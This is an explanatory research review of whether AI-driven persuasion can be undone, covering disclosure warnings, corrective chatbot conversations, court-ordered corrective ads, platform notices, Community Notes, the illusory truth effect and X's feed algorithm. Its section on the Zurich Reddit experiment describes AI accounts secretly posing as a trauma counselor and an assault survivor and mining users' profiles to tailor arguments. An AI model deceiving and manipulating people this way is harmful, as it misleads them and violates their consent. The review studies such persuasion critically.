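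Shoppers were harder to protect. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. More than half of these people still chose a sponsored book.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a more specific warning. In two of their three experiments, people watched a fake video in which a local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that said "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

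| Study | What people learned beforehand | Influence without the notice | Influence with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can have instructions to persuade | About 8.4 points | About 46% less |
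| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry labels | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% (difference could be due to chance) |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | This video is a deepfake | Guilt rating of 2.14 | Guilt rating of 0.62 |

In the deepfake experiment, a comparison group watched a version of the video in which background noise hid the confession, and gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. The video therefore added 2.43 points to perceived guilt, and the warning removed about 63% of that. In the first experiment, more than half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on what it showed when they judged him guilty.

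These viewers may not have been as irrational as they seem, because Carter was a fictional character, and people can think a film character guilty without believing that the film is real. They might be more careful with a real politician. It is harder to explain why a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, without making people more likely to think that this video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that such reminders create a general distrust of video, and they advise against using them.

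All the notices in the table came before the persuasive content, so the results show how far a warning can limit influence, not whether a later notice can undo it. The campaign group can no longer warn the readers of email B before they read it.

### What makes a corrective conversation work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied corrective conversations one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at about 81 out of 100 on average. In the standard conversation, an AI model answered each person's reasons with evidence. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared this conversation with several variants.

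| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was detectably weaker than the standard one. In that version, the AI told stories and appealed to empathy, and it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so the other features may still help a little. The ban on evidence removed several things at once, including sources and logical argument, so it is unclear which of them people need.

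The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth matters. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8. An unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. Relative to that baseline, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

Corrections also don't seem to require people to trust AI. Those who trusted it less changed their minds less, but even people well below the average level of trust moved by nearly 11 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people see them as AI.

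This is fairly good news for the campaign group. Its correction can be short and open about its purpose, and a person could write it, as long as it contains relevant evidence. The messages in the experiment addressed the reasons each participant had given, which a mass email can't do. But everyone who opened email B read the same claim about hospitals, so one message could address the main error, though not other conclusions readers had drawn from that claim.

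Disclosing an AI's aim may also weaken truthful corrections less than it weakens political persuasion. Disclosure roughly halved the AI's effect in the experiments on political attitudes, but the fall in conspiracy belief shrank only from 10.9 points to 9.1. This difference is uncertain because the margin of error just about allows for a halving there too. The reason may be that suspicion makes people discount a one-sided political case more than evidence that a theory is false.

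A successful correction may not help people recognize the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake, sometimes with help from a persuasive chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The sample is small, but the result gives no sign that people learned to check news items themselves.

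### Why did one correction work and the other fail?

No experiment has compared the conspiracy correction directly with the autocomplete notices, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The conspiracy correction may have worked because it could rebut specific false claims. A writer whose tool nudged her towards one view of the death penalty may not have learned anything false. If she hears only that the tool was biased, she doesn't know which of her thoughts to reconsider.

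In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT's standard notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no detectable effect when it followed the article. In a second experiment, a 77-word fact-check that criticized the article's evidence reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A general warning about AI, given beforehand, reduced it by 0.25, but that reduction could be due to chance, as could the difference between the warning and the fact-check. The article's influence was no longer detectable only when people received both the warning and the fact-check.

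A second possible explanation is that people hold on to arguments they wrote themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that writers may adjust their attitudes to match what they wrote, infer their attitudes from it, or remember those arguments more easily. A notice about the tool doesn't change any of that. The weaker effect of the plain list fits this explanation, but the shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits less well, unless the suggestions influenced what they typed anyway. If the explanation is right, the subscriber who told her brother about the hospitals in her own words may be harder to correct than someone who only read email B.

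Awareness could matter too. Most of the autocomplete writers denied that the tool had influenced them, and someone who thinks she was unaffected has no reason to change her answer. The people in the conspiracy study had to show that they understood the AI had told them falsehoods. But other experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough. Many deepfake viewers relied on a video they knew was fake. The labels and advance warning raised e-book shoppers' accuracy at identifying the promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%, but didn't clearly change what they chose. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot differently after a disclosure halfway through the session, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came at the same point, so the study can't separate its effect from the effect of time.

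The last explanation is that a tailored rebuttal works better than a general notice. *Just the Facts* suggests that the rebuttal's content matters more than the conversation around it. But a general warning reduced political persuasion by nearly half, so general notices can work. People may find a warning easier to apply to a chatbot that openly argues with them than to a phrase suggested in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci proposes testing warnings placed next to the biased suggestions.

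Two extra groups would help separate these explanations. Everyone in the conspiracy study received both the notice and the rebuttal before rating their belief again, so researchers could give some people only the notice. They could also follow the autocomplete task with a conversation that presents the other side's evidence. People who had never used the tool would need to have that conversation too. Otherwise, if the writers returned to their original attitudes, researchers couldn't tell whether the conversation had undone the tool's influence or a new argument had just pushed them the other way, as may have happened in the conspiracy study.

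## Can the people who saw a message be found and corrected?

Researchers who test a correction know which false claim each participant saw and can show the correction on the next screen. Outside an experiment, someone has to identify who saw which version of a message, contact those people, get their attention, and rebut the claim that influenced them, all before they act on it.

The losses along the way multiply:

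share of the total effect removed = share contacted × share of those who read the correction × share of the effect it removes in readers

Suppose a team can contact 60% of the people who saw a false claim, half of those contacted read the correction, and it removes 80% of the claim's effect on those who read it. The correction then removes 24% of the total effect (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24). A correction that removed the whole effect in everyone who read it would raise that only to 30%. If everyone the team contacted read the original correction, the figure would be 48%.

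The formula assumes that the claim influenced the people who read the correction as much as everyone else. Say the claim moved the whole audience by 5 points on average. If it moved the correction's readers by only 2 points, perhaps because they doubted it from the start, the correction removes less than 10% of the total effect. If it moved them by 8 points, perhaps because they are loyal subscribers who open and trust every email, the correction removes 38%.

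The readers of email B are unusually easy to find. The campaign group had to record who received which version to score its A/B test, and it can write to the same addresses. But the record doesn't include the subscriber's brother, and some readers will have donated before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Corrections inside later advertisements

A company that advertises on television has no list of the people who saw its advertisements. American regulators have sometimes made these companies include a correction in their next advertisements, which many of the same people will probably see.

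Warner-Lambert had to correct its claim about Listerine and colds in $10 million worth of advertising, which was about a year's budget, according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*. The correction also came late. The FTC issued its complaint in 1972, and the appeals court did not uphold the order until 1977.

*The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) examined four waves of national telephone surveys from the period of the Listerine corrective campaign and found a small but statistically significant drop in Warner-Lambert's image. Someone could think less of the company and still use Listerine for a cold.

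The FTC's order about Doan's pills was similar. It barred Novartis from claiming without evidence that Doan's worked better for back pain than other painkillers, and required future Doan's advertisements to disclaim that superiority, according to the opinion in *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission*. Commissioner Swindle noted that the FTC had not ordered corrective advertising on a full trial record for nearly 25 years.

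Under such an order, the correction reaches people who saw the old advertisements only if they also see the company's later ones, so a company that cuts its advertising corrects fewer people. Doan's accounted for only 1% to 3% of spending on painkiller advertising between 1988 and 1996, according to the FTC (1999), so even a disclaimer in every Doan's advertisement would have been a small part of the painkiller advertising people saw.

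The US tobacco companies' corrections took even longer. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the companies to publish statements on the harms they had misled the public about, including addiction, secondhand smoke and "light" cigarettes. The first statements appeared in November 2017, after years of appeals, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. People who started smoking or died from it during those eleven years did so before the companies had published any of the ordered corrections.

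*Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* notes that newspaper readership had also fallen by then. The companies still had to buy full pages in at least 50 newspapers, along with prime-time television spots five times a week for a year. They added the statements to their websites in June 2018 and to cigarette packs that November. The packs are probably the best targeted of these, because every buyer handles one, but they miss people who have quit and people exposed to secondhand smoke.

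*Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* examined whether adults who had seen the advertisements were more likely to intend or try to quit. Such a link is hard to interpret because smokers who already want to quit may be more likely to notice and remember the advertisements. An attempt to quit also does not show what the smoker now believes about nicotine or secondhand smoke.

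### Notices from platforms

Social media companies can contact users individually because users have accounts and the companies record much of their activity. After the 2016 American election, Facebook and Twitter both tried to tell users about any contact they had had with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that had run fake political accounts.

In *Continuing Transparency on Russian Activity* (2017), Facebook promised a tool that would show people which of the Internet Research Agency's pages and accounts they had liked or followed. The tool launched that December, but users had to look for it themselves, on a desktop computer. Facebook estimated that as many as 150 million Americans might have been exposed to the agency's content, but most of them could not find out from the tool, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook now lets you check to see if you followed Russian propaganda*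 (2017). It did not cover the agency's advertisements or posts that friends had shared.

Twitter (2018) instead sent emails, first to 677,775 people in the United States who had followed the agency's accounts or liked or retweeted their posts. Within days it expanded the effort to about 1.4 million people. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the larger group included people who had replied to, quoted or mentioned the accounts' posts, and some whose email settings might have blocked the earlier notice.

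Twitter acknowledged that the notices would not reach everyone who had seen the content. It had also suspended the accounts, so the posts were no longer public and recipients couldn't look up what they had read. Twitter also had difficulty identifying the source, and later found that it had wrongly linked 228 accounts to Russia.

These efforts told people that they had been in contact with a propaganda operation but didn't rebut what it had said. Twitter counted the people it notified, but that count doesn't show whether the notices changed what they believed. It also planned a short survey to get feedback from a few of them.

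Facebook came closer to correcting particular claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, it announced that it would show messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful misinformation that it had since removed (Rosen 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). The messages linked to a general list of myths, and critics found them vague, according to Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation*. In December 2020, Facebook replaced them with personal notifications. People who clicked on one saw a thumbnail of the post they had interacted with and an explanation of why it was false.

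People still had to click, though, and those who had only read the post got no notification. Rosen reports that by April 2020 Facebook had used similar messages to direct more than 2 billion people to health authorities' information about the virus, and that more than 350 million, or about one in six, had clicked through. These figures measure only reach and attention, and the people who clicked may already have been better informed.

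A company that sends corrections can also be wrong. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. It took the claim off the list in May, while investigations into the origin of the virus continued. Anyone Facebook had told during those months that the claim was false would have needed a second notice.

### Notes that arrive after most of the audience

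On X (formerly Twitter), users write many of the corrections. Contributors to its Community Notes program propose short notes for misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. A note appears under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The notes work well on people who see them in time. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It compares posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't, before and after the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average.

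Over a post's whole run, notes reduced reposts by only 14.9%. Half of the reposts in the first 36 hours typically came within 6.25 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites another estimate that a post has usually reached about 80% of its audience by the time a note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining 20% of the spread by 61.2%, it prevents about 12% of the total, close to the measured 14.9%. The first 80% of readers saw the post without the note, and some will never return to it.

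Replies from other users are much faster. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study in which 99.3% of misleading posts had received a debunking reply within two hours. But *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites a study in which people on Twitter ignored 73% of the corrections they got from other users.

Many misleading posts never get a visible note. A study cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes proposed for health posts never collected enough ratings for a verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the displayed notes it studied later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to do so.

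Some of the missing notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so these figures overstate how many falsehoods went uncorrected. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) avoids that problem with a smaller sample of 50 popular posts that made false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. Only five of them (10%) got a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. A median of five notes is rough, but two days is a long time for someone deciding whether to accept help from a relief agency.

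Community Notes has become faster and larger since those studies collected their data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. The team runs both Community Notes and the largest AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. On posts where that writer and someone else both proposed a note, the AI writer's note came first 60% of the time.

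Posts are a median of about three hours old when they enter the largest feed available to AI note writers, and a tenth enter within nine minutes of being posted. That is early enough to catch much of a post's spread. But readers see a note only after human raters have agreed on it, and AI doesn't remove that delay. Miller and colleagues so try to save raters' time, for example by deleting proposed notes that are unlikely to succeed. A note on Email B's claim about a rival's bill would be hard for any writer to get approved, because people who usually disagree would have to agree on it.

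X also tries to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), X notifies those who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but only once the note has been visible for 24 hours. Given the median delay Chuai and colleagues measured before a note appears, the notice would arrive about 42 hours after the post. In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that these people would also get a chat message, which is harder to overlook. People who only read the post don't receive either notice.

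### When everyone gets a different message

All these corrections depend on many people having seen the same thing. One note can reach everyone who opens a post, and one Listerine disclaimer can address fifty years of similar advertisements. But an AI system can give each person different wording or entirely different arguments.

Software may still be able to match messages to an existing correction if only their wording differs. Meta's *Community Notes*, which describes a similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, says the company will copy a note to "identical or nearly identical posts" if enough contributors agree. That rule may not cover looser paraphrases.

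*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) tested whether notes from X could also correct differently worded posts on Bluesky, another social network. Of 340 claims with helpful notes, 140 had at least one matching Bluesky post. The study found 916 matches in total, and 47.8% of these posts appeared when a helpful note already existed. Those posts could have carried a correction from the start, which is almost never possible with a newly written note.

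The team's automatic system found 70.1% of the known matches. In a separate test, 72.6% of the notes it would have attached were appropriate. So if an AI system published 1,000 paraphrases of one false claim, a matcher that performed equally well would miss about 300 and put some notes on posts where they didn't belong. A campaign that knew how the matcher worked could probably write paraphrases that were harder to catch.

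Private conversations are harder to find and correct, because outsiders can't see them and there is no public post to attach a note to. In the British experiments, GPT-4o made about nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence. If 20,000 people each had one such conversation, they would hear roughly 190,000 inaccurate claims in total. Many would be repeats, but no public statement could cover them all, and a list of the most common ones might not include any that a particular person had heard.

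If the chatbot's operator kept the transcripts, it could use an AI system to find the false claims in each one and write to the person about them, much as the correcting AI did in the conspiracy experiment. This would make individual correction cheap enough to attempt for a large audience, which was never possible for television advertising.

Finding and correcting people would also require a file that links their names or addresses to their political conversations, including whatever they revealed about their views and circumstances. The operator would have to keep that file for as long as an error might go undiscovered. The file would be just as useful to anyone planning another round of persuasion, and a thief or a government might want it too. An operator that deletes the transcripts quickly protects people's privacy but can no longer tell them which claims to doubt.

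### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, learned that some of their opponents had been AI systems. Researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 without asking the members for consent (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

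Some accounts falsely claimed personal experience. One posed as a trauma counselor, another as a survivor of sexual assault, and a third as a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that another bot searched people's profiles to tailor its replies to them.

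Members of the forum give a symbol called a delta to commenters who change their view. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. But the deltas are a public record of some of the people who were persuaded, so those people are far easier to find than the readers of an ordinary message.

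As planned, the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). By then, people who had argued with the first AI comments had gone about five months without knowing that AI had written them.

The disclosure did repair some things. Members learned that the personal stories were invented, so they could stop treating them as testimony. They could also object, and the moderators did so publicly. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead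 researcher had received a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

None of this could supply the missing consent or take back what the bot had gathered from people's profiles during the experiment. Members who learned that a commenter was a bot still didn't know which of its arguments were wrong. Some may have been sound, and a member persuaded by those had no reason to return to her old view. A general announcement might not be enough for members who had been moved by a false life story, since telling people afterward about the biased autocomplete tool did not reliably undo its influence.

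The announcement was also most likely to reach people who still visited the forum. Someone might have found a thread through a search engine in January, read the supposed trauma counselor's comment and left. That person would have given no delta and had no particular reason to come back in April. Even for the members who gave the 137 deltas, the count can't show how much the disclosure undid, because a delta records that a person changed her mind but not whether she later changed it back.

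## What do repeated exposure and a changed environment leave behind?

A visitor to r/changemyview may have read a single AI-written comment, while a regular could have read dozens over five months. Most experiments on AI persuasion test one message or one conversation, which is closer to the visitor's experience. But a campaign group may email its subscribers every week, and many people talk with chatbots daily. Repeated exposure can leave more behind for two reasons. A new message may arrive before the effect of the last one has faded, so the effects add up. People also change their surroundings, for example by following new accounts, and those surroundings keep influencing them after the original messages stop.

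### When effects add up

In the equation x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·m(t), the retention rate a determines how far repeated effects can add up. Suppose people have one persuasive conversation a month, and each shifts their views by 5 points. They keep 40% of the shift from each month to the next, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after a single conversation. The second conversation adds 5 points to the 2 left from the first, making 7. The third brings the total to 7.8, and the total then levels off near 8.3, which is 5/(1 − 0.4). With 80% retention, it would level off at 25, but it would take eleven conversations to get nine-tenths of the way there.

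At 40% retention, even years of monthly conversations would move people less than twice as far as one conversation does. A month after the last conversation, 3.3 points would remain.

Retention probably isn't constant, though. In the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, people still had about 14% of the shift, far more than if they had retained a steady 40% each month. If that 14% never fades, each conversation adds a permanent 0.7 points, and the total keeps growing. After twelve monthly conversations it would be about 14.6 points, 8.4 of them permanent. These figures extrapolate from single conversations, and the lasting part may also fade slowly.

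The equation also assumes that every later conversation moves people as much as the first. Real effects may saturate, because people who already agree have little further to move, and this would reduce the total most when effects fade slowly. For example, if the audience can shift by at most 15 points and each conversation closes a third of the remaining gap, the first conversation still adds 5 points. But the total settles at 6.8 points instead of 8.3 with 40% retention, and at 10.7 instead of 25 with 80%.

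People may also start to resist. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI and human persuaders tried to influence people's answers to a series of questions. People followed the AI's deceptive advice less and less as the questions went on, but followed its truthful advice about as often as before. Those who had resisted a deceptive AI were much harder for it to persuade afterwards, which didn't happen with human persuaders. These changes occurred within one experiment, so they don't show whether people would stay wary between monthly emails.

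### Why repeated claims seem truer

Repetition can also persuade without adding any argument. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read trivia statements that few of them could know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and they give the repeated ones higher ratings.

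The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so they seem to fit together better. Already disagreeing with a claim does not reliably prevent the effect, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports.

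*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with weak results that were probably missing. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement seems about as true as a new statement at the 64th percentile.

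The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, which are closer to email B than trivia is. In studies that collected ratings more than a week after exposure, it was 0.25, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.44. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found an effect at every delay. A monthly email could therefore still benefit from people's familiarity with the previous one.

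Each repetition of a statement raises its perceived truth by less than the one before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Truth ratings kept rising, but on a logarithmic curve, with the second encounter adding the most. On such a curve, going from 10 encounters to 20 adds as much as going from one to two. If email B's readers have already seen the claim about hospitals twice, ten more reminders would together add about two and a half times as much as the second encounter did.

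An AI system that rewords the claim every time probably wouldn't lose this advantage. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the effect was weaker when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same, though they had only 16 results for reworded statements.

The effect nearly disappeared when people had to judge whether statements were true on first reading them. It was 0.10, which could be due to chance. When people received some indication that a statement was false, the effect reversed, and repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Feedback that a statement was false worked particularly well and labels made no reliable difference, but both findings come from a handful of results. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

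This fits the evidence that corrections usually help and gives the campaign group another reason to send one. But subscribers don't normally rate an email's accuracy as they read it, so they lack the protection participants got from judging each statement at the start.

### Weeks of conversations with a chatbot

Several teams have followed people who talked with AI models for weeks, and the Talk2AI project comes closest to testing whether persuasion on public issues accumulates. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues analysed the project's conversations in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026). In the project, 770 Italian adults each had one conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same AI model and on the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics). After each conversation, they rated how convinced they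 were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

Participants' convictions mostly stayed the same, and there was no sign that four weeks of discussion weakened them. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. Participants varied more in how much opinion change they reported, and those who trusted AI models reported more. Many evidently felt that the AI had influenced them but remained about as sure of their original arguments.

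However, this is a weak test of accumulation. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the data, reports that the models were told to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than to argue for a fixed position. A model could therefore criticize someone's reasoning without opposing their conclusion. The website also suggested ways to challenge the AI.

Participants didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation, so the data can't show how much that conversation changed it. The description doesn't mention a comparison group that went without AI. The final data include only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who completed every session may differ from those who dropped out. This design can't support the word "only" in the analysis's title.

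In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did find larger effects after repeated use, though on beliefs about AI itself. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it either seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions, which they talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

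| Outcome, on a 0–100 scale | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding AI, after four weeks of use | The same difference, a month after one conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | 4.9 points | 0.9 points (undetectable) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points | 1.3 points (undetectable) |

Accumulation could explain the results in the table, but so could two other differences between the studies. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The single conversation's effect also had a month to fade, while the daily users answered at the end of a month of use, so one recent conversation might have produced a good part of the 4.9 points.

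Other measures changed in different ways during the four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also saw those versions as more like a friend and less like a tool. That difference averaged 14.5 points and had apparently formed within a week, then stayed about the same. Sadness about the conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose access. No single pair of values for a and b could describe all three effects, since the first faded despite continued exposure, the second levelled off and the third grew.

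In the month-long study of fake news by Rani and colleagues, participants' rate of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The rise may reflect growing deference, but agreeing more often was partly sensible because the chatbot made their judgments more accurate.

Two more experiments looked at whom people want to talk to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People given the flattering AI felt that interacting with other people took more effort and was less satisfying. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and its emotional support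 shifted their preferences even when they hadn't chosen that kind of conversation.

None of these experiments both exposed people to repeated arguments for one political position and tracked their agreement against a randomly assigned comparison group, so it is still unknown whether the effects of political persuasion by AI accumulate. Researchers could find out by giving some people four persuasive conversations and others only the last one, then surveying everyone on the same day.

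### Accounts that people keep following

The subscriber who read email B followed two accounts it recommended, so m in the equation falls after a rollback but doesn't reach zero, and the shift settles at b·m/(1 − a). If the two accounts give her a fifth as much exposure as the campaign did, she will keep a fifth of the shift the campaign would eventually have produced. She will keep it for as long as she follows them, even if each post's effect fades quickly.

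The best evidence on such changes comes from X, whose algorithmic feed is AI-optimized in the sense that software selects posts people are likely to engage with. This feed was the default, but users could switch to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

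Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one. The team could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some of the first group and off for some of the second.

Switching it on made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off had no detectable effect. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations, also towards conservative views. The reported p-value of 0.45 implies a range of about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal of 0.12. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own side than towards the other.

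| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

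Seven weeks after switching to the algorithm, people gave answers much like those of people who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm has most of its effect early and then levels off. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

The team asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common. People whose algorithm the team switched on also began to follow more conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations), while switching it off didn't noticeably change whom people followed.

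The team then examined the chronological feeds that people it had switched to the algorithm would have seen if they had gone back. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in these feeds than in those of people who had never switched, so returning to the old setting would not have restored the old feed. The comparison is randomized, but it relies on the minority of participants who ran the extension.

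### Why the X experiment doesn't prove persistence

The on and off comparisons involved different people, who had already chosen different feeds. The team never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. The result is consistent with the algorithm's influence persisting after people stop using it, but does not show this directly.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, used X more often, and were more likely to use it for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who reject the default setting might react more strongly when researchers impose it on them.

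Suppose the algorithm had once shifted its long-term users' opinions by the same 0.12 standard deviations. If half of that shift had faded within seven weeks of switching the algorithm off, the experiment would probably have detected the 0.06 change. So either most of the shift remained or the algorithm had never moved these users' opinions that far, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

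Even if the shift did remain, the users' beliefs might not have been durable. They were still following the same accounts, which may have been renewing the effect every day. This matters for reversal because an effect that depends on continued exposure would fade once they unfollowed those accounts, while a durable belief would survive.

Some summaries overstate the research. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), for example, states that the accounts people continued to follow explain why the two switches had different effects, whereas the paper in *Nature* says only that they help explain it.

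Independent researchers gave their views in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The philosopher Belén Laspra thought the idea of persistence was probably the study's most significant contribution. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher in political science and sociology, pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or weakens in the long term. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, praised the study's rigour but noted that a seven-week study can't show what years of exposure would do.

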